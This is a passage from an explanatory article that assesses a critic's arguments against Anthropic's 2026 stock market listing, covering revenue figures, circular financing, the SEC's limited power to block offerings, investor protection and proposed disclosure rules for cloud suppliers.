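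The first part is sound, but the second is much less certain. Scherer says revenue growth "slowed to a crawl" over the summer, which could be true even though third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than second-quarter revenue. Annualized revenue for the third quarter was only slightly above August's $65 billion, so monthly sales may have stopped rising quickly. He also cites a survey in which the share of Americans using AI at work fell from 46% to 33% in a year. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold over roughly the same period, so the survey is a poor measure of what its customers spend.

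*The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street* (Scherer, 2026) develops the third part, arguing that the sale would restore confidence for a while without fixing anything and would move risk from Silicon Valley and Wall Street to ordinary people. The sale itself moved less risk than Scherer implies, because existing shareholders were selling only about 3% of the shares on offer, according to the terms Anthropic filed two days before trading began. Anthropic was selling the rest to raise new money. But much of that money will go to suppliers, some of which are also shareholders, and early investors will be able to sell to index funds later, so Scherer's description could turn out to be right over several years.

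### Whether the SEC could have blocked the sale

The SEC generally can't stop a company from selling shares simply because they are a bad investment, as long as the company describes its business honestly and fully. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the SEC can refuse to let a company's registration statement take effect if it is plainly incomplete or inaccurate, and it can issue a stop order for the same kinds of false statement or omission that let investors sue. The company has a right to a hearing.

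The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not "approved or disapproved of these securities". As is usual, Anthropic delayed its registration until the SEC declared it effective. The SEC could have prolonged its review by asking more questions, but Anthropic could then have withdrawn the delay. The registration would normally have taken effect 20 days later unless the SEC found a legal reason to stop it.

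Scherer therefore needed evidence that the prospectus misled investors, but his strongest facts don't show this, because he took the commitments from Anthropic's own filings. He also objects that auditors hadn't checked the 2026 results, but the rules let companies include unaudited figures for part of a year if they label them. The circular deals might have given the SEC better grounds if Anthropic had hidden how much of its revenue came from its own investors, but Scherer's article doesn't show that it did.

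Some American states used to judge whether a share sale was fair to buyers. In 1980 Massachusetts stopped its residents from buying shares in Apple's public offering because officials thought the price was too high. Since 1996, federal law has prevented states from applying such tests to companies listed on the main national exchanges. The Apple decision looks foolish now, but refusals that protected buyers from worthless companies would have attracted less attention.

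### The case for letting people buy

Anthropic's defenders can point to its many large customers. By September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had spent more than $10 million, Rijo reported. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that for every $100 a group of customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was now spending $900, even counting those who had left. Circular deals with a few suppliers can't explain that many large customers. Future sales still aren't guaranteed, because these businesses could switch to a cheaper model, and some are start-ups whose own money comes from investors excited about AI.

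Scherer replies to optimists that AI can change the world and still ruin its investors. He gives the example of American railways in the 1870s, when companies built far more track than anyone could use and the collapse led to a long depression. Railways and fibre-optic cables remained useful for decades after their builders went bankrupt, but AI chips may be out of date in a few years, so a company that buys too many can't wait for demand to catch up.

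The listing has also made Anthropic easier to criticise. Before October, outsiders had to rely on leaks for most of its finances and could not work out what share of its commitments it could cancel. As a public company, it must now publish quarterly results and have its annual accounts audited. If the SEC had blocked the sale, Anthropic would still have owed its suppliers the same money, and retirement funds would still have owned Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Savers would therefore still have carried most of the risk, but most of this information would not have been public.

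Investors' freedom to judge for themselves is a good defence of direct share sales. Anthropic warned buyers that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and people who read that and bought anyway can't fairly complain that it misled them. The defence is weaker for someone whose 401(k) offers only five funds, three of which follow an index. An employer could add a fund that weights every company equally, which would cut that worker's exposure to the largest AI companies without stopping anyone else from buying them.

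Better disclosure by the suppliers would help more people than blocking one company's listing. To address Ramzanali's concern about circular financing, Congress could require cloud companies to report how much of their revenue comes from businesses they have invested in. In the invented example, investors would have seen that the cloud company's $10 billion in sales came from a customer it partly owned. The same rule would cover deals with OpenAI and AI companies that haven't listed yet.
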